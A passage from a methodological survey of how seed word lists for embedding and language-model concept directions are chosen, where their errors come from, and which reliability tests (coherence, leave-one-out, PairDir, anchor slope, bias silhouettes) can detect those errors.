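| Average of all ten pairs | 0.42 |

Capitalising (gal, guy) would give results almost unrelated to those from the lower-case pair, possibly because "Gal" and "Guy" are also first names. For (mary, john), the lower-case forms are the unusual ones, since edited news seldom prints "mary", and "john" has other meanings in lower case.

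Changing the form of the scored word has a similar effect. With (she, he), "surgeon" leans male but "surgeons" leans female. Zhang and colleagues compared four forms of each profession, using the 230 of 320 professions that had a vector for every form. Averaged over the ten pairs, agreement with the ordinary singular was 0.46 for plurals, 0.58 for capitalised words and 0.29 for words in all capitals. The measure based on a word's 100 neighbours was steadier, at 0.56, 0.66 and 0.40, presumably because the forms of a word share many neighbours.

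Lowercasing a corpus before training removes the choice between "guy" and "Guy", but it gives the common noun and the name a single, ambiguous vector.

### Words in a language model's vocabulary

Many language-model tokenizers assign different tokens to a word with and without a leading space, and with and without a capital, so "love" can have four vectors. Liu, Arora and colleagues plotted the unembedding vectors of three Llama-3.1 models along their top two principal components and found that tokens with and without a leading space formed two separate arms. In the smallest model, the two versions of the same word were on opposite arms, and the separation was sharper in the larger models.

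Seeds should therefore all have a leading space or all lack one. A program that looks for the version with a space and falls back on the version without it would mix the two. If it falls back more often at one pole, the difference between the versions becomes part of the direction.

Longer words often have no token of their own. The tokenizer of the Qwen-3 models, for example, splits "abhorrence" into "ab", "hor" and "rence". The simplest solution is to keep only words that are single tokens. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) did this in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, where they built axes such as kind–cruel from the embedding tables of Gemma-3 models, with ten antonym pairs per axis. They lost 59 of the 360 words that had human ratings, and dropped some axes, such as deserving–undeserving, for lack of antonym pairs. *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding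 Cluster Geometry* (2026) also restricts its antonym axes to whole-word tokens, which leaves between 6,322 and 30,932 tokens per model.

This rule ensures that each seed has its own vector, and it also excludes many rare words. But it could exclude more seeds from one pole than the other, because English often forms an opposite by adding a prefix such as "un-", and the tokenizer is more likely to split the longer word.

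Another solution is to average the pieces, as *AutoLexSteer* (2026) does for a baseline built from the embedding table. The average of these embeddings probably doesn't mean much, because the vector for "hor" reflects every word that contains it. The baseline had about a third of the steering effect of a vector from a middle layer and made the text much less fluent. The comparison changes both the layer and the method, so it doesn't show how much of the loss came from averaging pieces.

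Averaging makes more sense further into the model, where the activations of later pieces contain information from earlier ones. In *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages*, Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026) build sentiment directions from word lists in 11 languages and average the activations of each entry's pieces at every layer. They prefer this to using only the last piece because earlier research found that the last piece was an inconsistent guide to sentiment in models such as Llama. The early pieces still dilute the average, because in a model that processes text from left to right, the activation for "ab" contains no information about the letters that follow.

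With the unembedding matrix, a multi-token word can be represented by its first piece, since the model has to produce that piece first, but this doesn't distinguish words that begin with the same token. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) compares the unembedding vectors of software tools' names. Twelve pairs of names began with the same token, so the difference between their first pieces was zero. Adding up the vectors of all the pieces in each name allowed these pairs to be included in the comparison. *LocUS* (2026) keeps the pieces separate. It tokenises about 140 words that distinguish two collections of text and uses the unembedding vectors of all the resulting tokens to define a subspace, so a fragment contributes its own vector just as a whole word does.

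The activation at a word's last piece can work if the model has already rebuilt the word there. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, split words that Llama 2 normally processes as one token into two. They compared the activation at the last piece, near the end of the model, with that of the intact word. At the input, the last position has only its own token's vector. In the second layer, attention adds a signal from the first piece, and the layer's feed-forward network combines it with the vector already there. Across 12 models, this rebuilding happened mostly in the first 6% to 30% of the layers.

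Some splits failed. "Po" and "or" produced an activation with a cosine of 0.91 to that of "poor", but "err" and "or" reached only 0.48 with "error". After "advance" and "d", the model predicted continuations such as "raft", as if "d" were the start of a new word. A simple linear test on early activations predicted success or failure with an area under the curve of 0.94 (0.5 is chance), so a researcher could in principle use it to screen seeds. Busigin and Pinter left out words that have no single token, which are the words for which a researcher needs the last piece's activation. The model may handle those words better because it has seen their usual split in training.

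Taking activations from a whole prompt avoids having to choose among the tokens of a split word. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, used the same survey as the 2025 study and kept all 360 words. They placed each word in four prompts, such as a request to define it, and averaged the activations over all the tokens and then over the prompts. Using only the last token of each prompt gave consistent results. The surrounding words are the same for every seed, so subtracting one pole from the other largely cancels their effect.

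The strongest correlations with human ratings were above 0.8, compared with about 0.7 in the embedding tables, while the weakest were around 0.3 in both studies. The two studies used different main models (Llama and Gemma) and some different axes, so the improvement may not be due to the prompts alone.

### Seeds in chosen sentences

A request to define "green" doesn't tell the model which sense the researcher has in mind. Lucy and colleagues deal with this by choosing sentences in which each seed has the intended sense. Their seeds are adjectives from WordNet, a dictionary database that groups synonyms and links antonyms, and they obtain the vectors from BERT:

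1. Collect up to 1,000 Wikipedia sentences that contain the adjective.
2. Hide the adjective and have BERT assign probabilities to words that could fill the gap.
3. Discard the sentence if the antonyms are on average more probable than the synonyms.
4. Rank the remaining sentences by the average probability of the synonyms, and average the seed vectors from the top 100.

For "green" in the sense of inexperienced, a sentence about green recruits who had never seen a battle would rank high because "inexperienced" fits the gap, while a sentence about a green door would rank low. The antonym rule matters because opposites fit many of the same sentences, as "good" and "bad" do in a sentence about a film.

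Three annotators then ranked five sets of axes by how well the top results described 11 occupation categories. The table gives the average ranks, where 1 is best. The 95% intervals are between ±0.3 and ±0.5. Rescaling means giving every dimension a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across a large sample of words.

| Source of seed vectors | Without rescaling | With rescaling |
|---|---|---|
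| GloVe | 3.49 | not ranked |
| BERT, random sentences | 3.58 | 2.64 |
| BERT, chosen sentences | 3.33 | 1.97 |

Choosing the sentences made little difference by itself. Rescaling helped more, and combining the two worked best, here and on a check of the axes' internal consistency. The intervals for the two rescaled versions overlap slightly, so the benefit of choosing sentences is less certain than that of rescaling.

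The method replaces the choice of words with choices about the collection of sentences, their permitted length, how many to keep and which layers to use (Lucy and colleagues joined the last four). Split words are also a problem again, because BERT can fill the gap only with single-token adjectives. If a pole has no such adjectives, the method uses random sentences instead. Because the top 100 sentences are chosen for the pole as a whole, a single adjective can supply all of them, and a pole with ten listed adjectives then effectively has only one seed.

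## Where seed lists come from and the errors they contain

A seed can be common, unambiguous and a single token, and still be the wrong word for the concept. How wrong words get into a list depends largely on where the researcher found it. Antoniak and Mimno collected 178 seed sets from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias and sorted their sources, where they could determine them, into seven kinds:

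| Source of the seeds | Papers | Benefit | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The corpus under study | 7 of 18 | The words are frequent in that corpus | Unintended words get in unless someone cleans the list |
| Earlier papers on bias | 7 of 18 | Other researchers have tried the list on many datasets | Frequencies and meanings may differ in the new corpus |
| Psychology and other social sciences | 6 of 18 | Earlier validation, and results that can be compared | Researchers may take the validation for granted |
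| The author's judgement | 5 of 18 | Precise words, often chosen after close reading | The author's own social biases |
| Dictionaries and lexicons | 3 of 18 | Earlier rounds of checking | The checks may not hold for a new kind of text |
| Crowd workers | 2 of 18 | Current associations and stereotypes | The crowd's stereotypes become part of the list |
| Population records | 2 of 18 | Names and jobs common in a given group | Mostly American data and crude categories |

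The counts add up to 32 because many papers used several kinds of source. Researchers who took a list from elsewhere often edited it by hand, so personal judgement affected more than five of the papers. Van der Togt and colleagues rechecked all 18 papers and confirmed the counts.

### How a source becomes an error

The WEAT's 25 unpleasant words come from psychology, where they had worked well in tests of people. They include "cancer", "jail", "prison", "poverty" and "divorce". People find these things unpleasant, but a word embedding records which words occur in similar contexts. If an embedding were trained on health articles with many pieces on breast cancer, words for women would move closer to "cancer", and women would score as less pleasant than men whatever the writers thought of women.

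Whether "jail" is an error depends on what the researcher wants to measure. The word belongs on the list if the concept is how often a group appears in connection with bad things, but not if it is the writers' attitude toward the group, because articles arguing that too many Black Americans are in prison would make Black Americans score as unpleasant. Many published lists don't define the concept clearly enough to settle the question.

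A list from Empath, a text-analysis tool whose makers had crowd workers approve the words, shows another error. The list for domestic work has 41 words, including "mom" and "mum". A researcher who uses it to test whether a corpus associates women with housework therefore has words for women in both the target list and the housework list. If each of the two words has a cosine 0.4 higher with the female targets than with the male ones, together they add 0.8/41, or about 0.02, to the measured gap. In a list of eight words, they would add 0.1.

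Empath's list for ugliness has 59 words. Six are about body weight ("fat", "chubby", "pudgy", "obese", "fatty" and "overweight"), four are about baldness or wrinkles, and three are "crippled", "disfigured" and "deformed". A direction built from this list would rate descriptions of heavy, old or disabled people as ugly partly by definition. Having a crowd approve the words does not prevent this if most of its members share the stigma.

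The two lists of 20 surnames for Black and white Americans come from population records. They differ in only one name because the most common surnames in the two groups are largely the same. Garg and colleagues, who used the lists in 2018, noted that the available census data could not separate some racial categories. The Black and white lists scored 0.05 on Antoniak and Mimno's coherence measure, which runs from 0 (no separation) to 1. Lists of "Asian" and "Chinese" surnames scored 0.11. Of the 17 Chinese names, 15 are also on the Asian list, so the contrast is mostly between five Korean and South Asian names and two Chinese ones.

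A flawed list can still get a high coherence score. One published list for Asian people reads "asian, asian, asian, asia, china, asia", and its counterpart for white people includes "america" twice and "europe" once. The repetitions presumably come from matching each entry to one for another group. They give "asian" half the weight in its pole, and much of the contrast is between continents, not people. The pair still scored 0.91. Female and male lists ranging from "countrywoman" and "countryman" to "menopause" and "andropause" scored only 0.38. Those lists also match "governesses" with "governors", which adds a difference in power to the one in gender.

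Words extracted from a corpus can be even worse. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) lists candidate words that its researchers extracted from a hate-speech dataset to measure racial bias. The candidates include "amazing", "awesome", "nice" and "giveaway" for white targets, and "goin", "shorty" and "bruh" for African-American targets. The white set is partly praise, so a test would find it close to pleasant words in almost any corpus. These were only candidates, but they show why such lists need cleaning.

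### Why resampling a list does not reveal its errors

Researchers often test a result by resampling the seed list, for instance with a bootstrap, which draws new lists of the same length from the original with replacement. Suppose that a share $f$ of the words at one pole have an unwanted component $h$. The pole mean then contains $f\,h$, and each bootstrap list contains on average the same share $f$ of those words. The share varies from list to list with a standard deviation of

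$$\sqrt{\frac{f(1-f)}{n}} .$$

In the ugliness list, 13 of 59 words are about weight, ageing or disability, so $f$ is 22% and the standard deviation is about 5 percentage points. The chance that a bootstrap list contains none of the 13 is $(46/59)^{59}$, about one in 2.4 million. Even a thousand bootstrap lists will almost certainly never produce a direction free of the stigma these words carry. The interval around the result is therefore centred on the wrong value, even if it is narrow. Splitting the list in half has the same weakness, because the halves agree partly because they contain similar errors.

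Leaving out one word at a time can expose a single bad seed. If "cancer" were the only medical word on a list, removing it would noticeably change the scores of medical words. But when "jail", "prison", "murder" and "assault" all pull the direction towards crime, the other three still do so after any one is removed, so this test can miss the problem.

A better test is to remove the whole suspect group of seeds, but someone must first read the list and identify that group. Another is to compare lists from different kinds of source, as a multiverse analysis can do. This works only if the lists have different faults, and they may share some because seven of the 18 papers took seeds from earlier papers on bias.

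### Old lists in new settings

A seed list that works in one corpus can fail in another. In the 2024 study of bias metrics, the word "computation" from the WEAT's mathematics list did not occur in the researchers' Twitter corpus, so they dropped it. To keep the two target sets equal in size, they also removed a randomly chosen word, "symphony", from the arts list. Both changes are reasonable and reported in the study, but the random choice could just as well have removed "poetry". Running the test with each of the eight arts words left out in turn would show whether the choice affected the result.

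Word meanings also change over time. "Awful", one of the seeds for ugliness, could mean awe-inspiring in the nineteenth century, so in old books it would shift the direction towards religion and grandeur. First names go out of date faster, since those typical of one generation may be rare in the next. A researcher who uses one list to measure a stereotype across 200 years of books can't tell whether the stereotype or the seeds changed without checking the seeds in each period.

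Some seed pairs have no equivalent in other languages. Turkish uses a single pronoun for "he" and "she", so it has no counterpart to the pair that contributes most clearly to an English gender direction. Researchers have extended the WEAT to 24 languages and added words suited to each culture. The added words make the lists more appropriate but the scores harder to compare between languages.

*Anchoring race* (2026) tested how well seed lists for race carry over between three embeddings, trained on American-centred news, South African news and Wikipedia. Names worked well as seeds. Those from sub-Saharan Africa and Europe generalised better than American names and agreed best with human ratings. A study of American attitudes, however, needs a contrast between Black and white Americans, which is a different concept from a contrast between African and European names.

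A reused list may also produce scores that start too high to show an increase. *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026) took its word pools from a 2025 paper and asked three language models to assign the words to social groups. Before the researchers gave the models any personality to imitate, 21 of the 24 scores were already at the maximum of 1. This test used prompts instead of vectors, but a list of very strongly stereotyped words could cause the same problem in an embedding.

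### Lists from lexicons and language models

Newer studies often choose seeds by a rule. Liu and colleagues, for instance, take the most extreme single-token words in the NRC-VAD lexicon for their emotion axes. Anyone with the same version of the lexicon and the same tokenizer can reproduce the list, and the researcher cannot favour particular words.

The rule doesn't exclude other concepts, because ratings correlate with topics. *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) fitted directions in GloVe to human ratings of 13,915 English words. The unpleasant end of the valence direction had words about crime ("criminal", "violent") and moral condemnation ("heinous", "vile"). The dominance direction had words such as "wonderful" and "fantastic" at one end and "cholera", "plague" and "suicidal" at the other, so it seems to measure pleasantness and health as well as control. These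 directions came from a regression on all the ratings, and averaging only the most extreme words could give somewhat different ones. Even so, seeds chosen from a rating lexicon could include the same topics, crime and illness, that make the WEAT's unpleasant list doubtful. The two lists, despite their different origins, would then agree because they share those topics rather than because they both capture unpleasantness.

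*AutoLexSteer* first ranked candidate words by their distance from a target word in WordNet, a dictionary database, to find words related to the target but distinct from it. Some of the nearest words were synonyms and some good candidates were far away, so *AutoLexSteer* then used the language model GPT-4o to filter the candidates.

Language models now write whole lists. Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, turned to them because they found published lists too short, ambiguous or incomplete. Some lists used "nurse" as a word for women, one included the pair "cow" and "bull", and one covered only three religions. Their procedure has four steps:

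1. Prompt a model several times for words that refer to a group, with quality criteria and examples, and merge the answers.
2. Count each word in a reference corpus.
3. Remove words that never occur.
4. Select a fixed number of the remaining words, either the most frequent or the first that the model produced, and have people check them.

Görge and colleagues require a seed word to refer to the group or one of its members, to be correctly spelled and unambiguous, and to have no stereotyped association. They also exclude compounds and proper names, the latter because "Jordan" can be a man or a woman, and a man called "Markus" need not be a Christian. *Anchoring race* found names effective, but it averages over many names, so a few ambiguous ones have little effect. Görge and colleagues count how often a text mentions a group, so every ambiguous name adds errors to the count.

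For the same reason, one of their guidelines does not carry over to concept directions. The guideline is that adding words to a complete list should not change the measured balance between groups. A list ordered by frequency reaches that point early because rare words add little to a count, but a plain average of vectors gives a rare word as much weight as a common one.

There is little direct evidence on model-written seeds. *AutoLexSteer* started with 500 raw clue lists for each pair of words and kept about 130 after applying four filters. Some rejected lists contained the answer itself, another form of it or a near-synonym. The filters also removed near-duplicates and lists that the steered model could not distinguish, so the survival rate of about 25% does not measure accuracy.

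*Whose Centre Holds?* (2026), a study of race dimensions, used GPT-5 to write a list of neutral everyday words. The researchers removed words with plausible racial associations, mainly occupations, then asked five people to rate the rest for neutrality and kept the 180 words with an average rating of "mostly neutral" or better. The raters agreed no more than expected by chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.03, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Low agreement is partly to be expected if nearly all the words are neutral, because the ratings then differ mostly by noise. But it means the human check added little information about which words to remove.

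None of these studies made the obvious comparison of building the same concept direction once from a model's list and once from a human list. In theory, model-generated lists call for caution because repeated runs of one model produce more words, but all depend on the same learned associations. If a model associates "pleasant" mainly with holidays and weather, ten runs will all reflect that, much as the crowd workers agreed about "fat". Using a model's own seeds to measure or steer that same model could inflate the apparent agreement further.

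### Two poles that are not mirror images

Even a list without any obviously wrong words can go with an opposite list that behaves differently. A researcher who subtracts one pole mean from the other usually treats zero as neutral. *Whose Centre Holds?* questions this for race. The study built directions from African and European names in three embeddings, scored the 180 neutral words, and found that they leaned towards the white pole:

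| Embedding | Average score of neutral words, all names pooled |
|---|---|
| Wiki-News (Wikipedia, web pages and news) | −0.31 |
| South African news | −0.04 |
| Google News | −0.04 |

A negative score places a word on the white side. In the Wiki-News embedding, between 85% and 96% of positive words fell on that side, depending on the names used, but so did at least 99% of neutral words, so the result for positive words alone is not strong evidence of bias. The researchers interpret the overall lean toward white as whiteness serving as the unmarked norm in text.

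The lean has a simple form. If $\bar w$ is the mean vector of the neutral words, and $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are the two pole means, the average score is proportional to

$$\bar w\cdot(\bar a-\bar b),$$

which is zero only if ordinary vocabulary is equally close to both. An equal number of names at each pole does not ensure this. The lean affects claims that a word is "white" or "Black", but an offset that is the same for every word does not change their ranking. It also cancels in the WEAT, which subtracts the scores of one target set from those of the other.

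Word frequency, rather than whiteness as a norm, could also cause the lean towards white. European names are probably more common than African ones in these corpora, and a frequency mismatch moves common words towards the more common pole. The researchers regressed the scores on frequency, which explained less than 17% of the variance. But the neutral words were all common, so the regression could hardly detect a shift that affected all of them alike. A second test, with 189 rare neutral words, is more informative. These words still leaned white in the Wiki-News embedding, averaged near zero in the South African one, and leaned slightly towards the Black pole in the Google News one for most sets of names. Frequency could therefore account for much of the lean in the South African and Google News embeddings, but not for the Wiki-News result.

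The lean was towards white in all 1,000 resamples, each using 80% of the names, so no small group of names caused it. Resampling can't show whether the lean comes from whiteness as a norm or from a frequency mismatch, because every resample would contain the same mismatch.

The study also reports that one pole often dominates the combined score, which is a word's score on one pole minus its score on the other. The researchers predicted the combined score from each pole's scores separately and compared the shares of variance explained. The Black pole's scores explained far more in Google News, and the white pole's scores did in South African news. The researchers called this imbalance "overshoot" and found that in 87% of comparisons it favoured the pole whose scores varied more.

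Most of this pattern follows from subtraction. If $\rho$ is the correlation between $P$ and $Q$, the difference between the two shares is

$$R_P^2-R_Q^2=\frac{(\sigma_P^2-\sigma_Q^2)(1-\rho^2)}{\sigma_{P-Q}^2},$$

which is positive whenever $P$ varies more than $Q$. The same would happen with names of flowers and insects. (Rescaling the separate scores changes their variances but not the shares explained, which may account for the exceptions.) Overshoot is still worth checking, because it shows when a supposedly two-ended score mostly measures closeness to one end. One cause can be how similar the seeds are to each other. If a pole has many seeds of length 1, the squared length of their mean is roughly their average cosine. A tight set with an average cosine of 0.5 therefore has a mean about 1.6 times as long as a loose set with an average of 0.2, and other things being equal its scores vary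 more.

### What to record

Many of these errors are easy to see in the full list, but Antoniak and Mimno often had trouble finding it. Some lists existed only in code, and others were online at a location the paper did not mention. For more than one project, sources contradicted each other. In several cases they could not tell which seeds belonged to which experiment, and for one paper they never found the full list.

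"Bad Seeds" lists 178 seed sets, each with an identifier, category, stated justification, kind of source and link. Even so, its own appendix contains a mistake: one shuffled list of male seeds omits "boy", so it has nine words while the female list has ten.

A usable record needs a little more than the catalogue contains. The mathematics list from the Twitter study can serve as an example:

| Field | Example of an entry |
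|---|---|
| Concept definition | Mathematics as a school and university subject |
| Source | A 2002 psychology study by Nosek and colleagues, reused in the WEAT |
| Version | The eight words as printed, in lower case, with a date and an identifier that the results also cite |
| Exclusions | "Computation", absent from the corpus; "symphony", removed at random from the arts list |
| Frequencies | The count of every seed in the Twitter corpus, next to the counts for the opposing list |
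| Reason for each choice | "Addition" kept, although many of its uses will be in the phrase "in addition" |

The last field takes the most work to fill in and is the most likely to reveal an error. Someone who has to justify "mom" as a seed word for housework will probably delete it.

For a list from a lexicon, the version field should give the edition and the selection rule. For a model-written list, it should give the model's name and version, the full prompt, the number of runs and every word that a person rejected. The prompt alone is not enough, because the model may return different words next time or no longer be available. Some tools also give users no explanation of why each word is on the list. For example, *Exposing the Unsaid* (2026) describes a tool for exploring bias in language models, and the tool's prompt requires 40 relevant words with no additional text.

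*Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) is a better example. Its researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro write a list of rare words after lists from WordNet and another word-finding service proved too noisy. A frequency of zero could mean that a word was very rare or that Gemini had invented it, so they checked WordNet and a public-domain dictionary for the six words that had no recorded frequency. They then released the whole list with the result of each check in its own column. These checks show that the words exist and are rare. A seed list would also need a column showing whether each word fits the definition of the concept, which cannot be determined by looking the word up in a dictionary.

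## Tests of a seed set before it is used

Even a careful record of where a seed list came from does not show how its words behave in a particular embedding. Researchers have proposed several tests for this, all of which can be run before scoring any words of interest. Most of them check only reliability, meaning whether the seeds are consistent with one another, so evidence of validity has to come from outside the list.

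### Coherence

Antoniak and Mimno compute a coherence score from only an embedding and the two seed sets. They build a direction, rank the whole vocabulary by cosine similarity to it, and take the difference between the two sets' average ranks, scaled to run from 0 to 1. If one set has an average rank of 5,000 in a vocabulary of 100,000 and the other has an average rank of 95,000, the score is 0.9.

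A low score indicates that the poles overlap or lie close together. Two artificial lists of foods, both containing "onions", scored 0.552 in an embedding of *New York Times* articles, while published lists for career and family scored 0.933 in an embedding of Wikipedia.

High scores are harder to interpret because any two clearly different topics will separate. In the newspaper embedding, "mile, miles, yards, yard, feet" against "example, instance, purposes, explanation, shorthand" scored 1.000 after rounding, although distances and examples are not opposites.

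Coherence is also inflated because each seed helped to build the direction used to rank it. Suppose word vectors have length 1 and point equally often in every direction. With $n$ unrelated seeds per pole, the cosine between a seed and the direction has an average magnitude of about $1/\sqrt{2n}$, which is 0.32 for five seeds. In 100 dimensions, the number Antoniak and Mimno used, the cosines of other words have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. Ten unrelated words split into two poles of five would therefore have a coherence of about 0.98. Real vectors are less evenly spread, so a researcher should find the baseline by scoring random lists of the same length in the same embedding.

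### Leaving one seed out

Lucy and colleagues remove this advantage by leaving out one seed adjective at a time, building the axis from the rest, and computing the cosine between the axis and the omitted adjective. The cosine should be positive for a seed from the first pole and negative for one from the second, so they reverse the sign for the second pole. The average of these values over a pole's seeds is its self-consistency, $C$, and an axis passes if $C\ge 0$ at both poles.

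Of 723 axes built from GloVe vectors, 503 passed. The most inconsistent axes were often about directions in space, such as east–west and left-handed–right-handed. People use "east" and "west" in nearly the same sentences, so the two sets of vectors barely differ. Axes built from BERT were also inconsistent for these pairs and for lower-class–upper-class.

| Source of seed vectors | Average $C$ | Axes that passed |
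|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.101 | 503 |
| BERT, random sentences | 0.084 | 393 |
| BERT, random sentences, rescaled | 0.111 | 468 |
| BERT, chosen sentences | 0.101 | 436 |
| BERT, chosen sentences, rescaled | 0.133 | 512 |

The human rankings of these five methods, described earlier, give some support to the test. The order by $C$ matches the order by average rank, apart from the tie at 0.101. The three annotators agreed fairly well (Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.629). But the rankings compare five ways to obtain vectors, not good and bad seed lists, and the annotators judged only axes that had already passed the test.

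Zero is a low threshold for $C$, since very roughly a quarter of the axes would pass if words were assigned to the poles at random. The rule also has a gap when the chosen sentences all come from a single adjective. Lucy and colleagues could not leave that adjective out, so they set $C$ to zero, which counts as a pass.

The test can catch a seed that belongs at the other pole, or a list whose words have little in common. It can't catch shared seed error. Let $p^{+}$ and $p^{-}$ be the average vectors of the two pools from which the seeds come, so that $\Delta=p^{+}-p^{-}$. A held-out seed's quirks are independent of the direction, so they average out of its dot product with it. Adding the expected results for the two poles then gives

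$$p^{+}\cdot\Delta-p^{-}\cdot\Delta=\lVert\Delta\rVert^2=D .$$

Here $D$ includes the shared error. In the earlier illustration, $D$ was 0.2 and a quarter of it was error. With ten seeds per pole, the average $C$ is about 0.16, and removing the error would lower it to 0.13, so the error makes the list look better.

### Agreement among pairs

PairDir, which Boutyline and Johnston proposed in 2023, is for seeds that come in pairs. It is the average cosine between the pair differences. With $o_i=x_i-y_i$ for each of $k$ pairs,

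$$\text{PairDir}=\frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(o_i,o_j).$$

The invented example from the first section shows what this detects. Its seed pairs are love–agony, laughter–filth and rainbow–poison. Each word has two coordinates, the first for pleasantness and the second for closeness to schools. In the second row of the table, "diploma" replaces "rainbow". In the third row, words from graduation speeches replace all three pleasant seeds. Each of these words is as pleasant as the one it replaces but 6 higher on the school coordinate.

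| Pleasant seeds replaced | Pair differences | PairDir | Cosine of "exam" with the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (7, 0), (6, 0), (5, 0) | 1.00 | −0.24 |
| One | (7, 0), (6, 0), (5, 6) | 0.76 | +0.08 |
| All three | (7, 6), (6, 6), (5, 6) | 0.99 | +0.51 |

In the second row, (5, 6) has a cosine of $5/\sqrt{61}=0.64$ with both (7, 0) and (6, 0). Those two have a cosine of 1 with each other, so the average of the three cosines is 0.76. The average for the "diploma" pair alone is 0.64, against 0.82 for each of the others, so a researcher can see which pair to inspect. With three bad seeds, the differences are almost parallel again and PairDir returns to 0.99, even though the error in the score of "exam" is much larger than before.

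text2map's *Juxtaposing “Anchor” Terms*, a tutorial for a text-analysis package, applies the test to eight pairs for softness and hardness in the Google News embedding. PairDir is 0.169, well below the average cosine of 0.5 that Zhang and colleagues found for gender pairs in the same embedding. Soft–hard has the highest figure, at 0.297, and delicate–dense the lowest, at −0.004. Dropping delicate–dense would raise the average to 0.226. Putting these averages into the earlier formula for the stability of a direction, the expected cosine between two directions from different lists of the same kind rises from 0.62 with eight pairs to 0.67 with seven.

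Part of the agreement is artificial, because the three pairs with the highest figures (soft–hard, softer–harder and softest–hardest) are one pair in three grammatical forms.

Pairs that share a word cause a similar problem. If $x$, $y$ and $z$ are unrelated vectors of equal length, the cosine between $x-y$ and $z-y$ is 0.5, because both contain $-y$. The tutorial tests 100 random words as partners for "dense" while delicate–dense is still in the list. The best is "vomitous", with a mean cosine of 0.057 across the eight pairs. The shared word alone could account for this result, since a cosine of 0.5 with delicate–dense and zero with the other seven pairs would give a mean of about 0.06.

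The package's ready-made list for purity has the same fault, since it contains both purity–impurity and purity–dirt. An option described in the documentation page *test_anchors* also has this fault, because it pairs every word at one pole with every word at the other. With eight words per pole, 22% of the comparisons between the resulting pairs involve a shared word, so unrelated seeds would score about 0.11.

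PairDir also doesn't show whether the pairing matters, but the comparison with shuffled pairs that Fournier and colleagues made would be easy to add.

Boutyline and Johnston report that PairDir explained the accuracy of axes better than other measures of reliability did. *Anchoring race* used PairDir together with a measure based on principal components, and found that the African and European names that scored best also agreed best with human ratings. Twenty-six people rated how strongly each name was associated with Africa or Europe, with moderate agreement (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.62). Because the rated names were also the seeds, the comparison shows that the direction puts its own seeds in a sensible order, but it doesn't show how well the direction measures stereotypes about other words.

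### Replacing seeds with random words

Taylor, Stoltz and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation-Based Slope Metric for Anchor List Reliability in Word Embedding Spaces*, compare seeds with random words instead. Their anchor reliability coefficient ("anchor" is another name for a seed) also works for a concept with only one pole. For a two-ended direction, the text2map version has these steps:

1. Set aside about half of the seeds at each pole and build the direction from the rest.
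2. Make a series of simulated documents. The first contains only the held-out seeds of one pole. Each later document swaps one seed for a random word until only random words remain, and then the held-out seeds of the other pole replace those one by one.
3. Measure the similarity of each document to the direction.
4. Fit a straight line to the similarities in the order of the series and record its slope.
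5. Repeat 100 times with different halves of the lists and average the slopes.

Eight seeds at each pole give nine documents of four words each. Similarity falls steadily from the first document to the last if the seeds work, but stays flat, with a coefficient near zero, if they do no better than random words. The program also estimates each seed's contribution from the change in similarity when that seed enters or leaves the series.

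Like leaving one seed out, this avoids testing seeds on a direction computed from those same seeds, but neither method can detect an error that the seeds share.

The code in *R/utils-embedding-relco.R* draws the random words once and then only reorders them, so all 100 runs depend on the same few words. The program also runs a t-test on the 100 slopes as if they were independent, although they reuse the same seeds. Increasing the number of runs to 10,000 would therefore make the p-value much smaller without adding any evidence. It is better to repeat the whole procedure with several sets of random words and report the range of coefficients.

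Taylor and colleagues validated the coefficient for words against dictionaries made by experts and by crowd workers, and for documents against social media posts that experts had annotated. Because these standards are external, the validation is more informative than agreement with another internal test. But the coefficient is a slope in units of similarity, so there is no general threshold for a good list, and a slope above zero shows only that the seeds do better than random words.

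### Bias Silhouette Analysis

The tests so far examine a direction. Spliethöver and Wachsmuth (2021) instead examine the final bias score in *Bias Silhouette Analysis*, asking how much it would change if some seeds were missing from the embedding. They compute the score with a small random subset of the seeds, then recompute it as they add a few words at a time until the list is complete. They repeat this 100 times and plot the lowest and highest score at each subset size. The area between the two curves is the silhouette.

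The robustness score is the share of the plot that the silhouette does not cover, so 1 means the score never changed. The accuracy score requires two reference embeddings, one biased and one unbiased, and measures how far apart their average scores are. It is 0.5 if there is no difference and 1 if the difference is as large as the scale allows. The biased embedding was a set of GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion words of web text, and the unbiased one was ConceptNet Numberbatch, whose makers had deliberately reduced its bias.

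The table compares the WEAT with RNSB, a measure that uses a sentiment classifier. "Group" marks results from varying the words for social groups, and "concept" marks results from varying the sentiment words or, for gender, the professions.

| Lists varied | WEAT robustness (GloVe) | RNSB robustness (GloVe) | WEAT accuracy | RNSB accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity, group | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
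| Ethnicity, concept | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Gender, group | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Gender, concept | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Religion, group | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Religion, concept | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

Robustness scores make results look more stable than they are, because they measure the spread relative to the whole scale. The WEAT effect size runs from −2 to 2, so a robustness of 0.70 means that the lowest and highest effect sizes were 1.2 apart on average. That gap is most of the 1.50 effect size that Caliskan and colleagues found for flowers and insects. Much of the spread may come from the smallest subsets, so the full curves are more useful than the single score.

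Long lists were not always robust. With RNSB, the 6,484 sentiment words had robustness scores of 0.59 and 0.57, while the 290 professions scored 0.78. Robustness also depended on the embedding, since RNSB scored 1.00 for the ethnicity sentiment words on Numberbatch.

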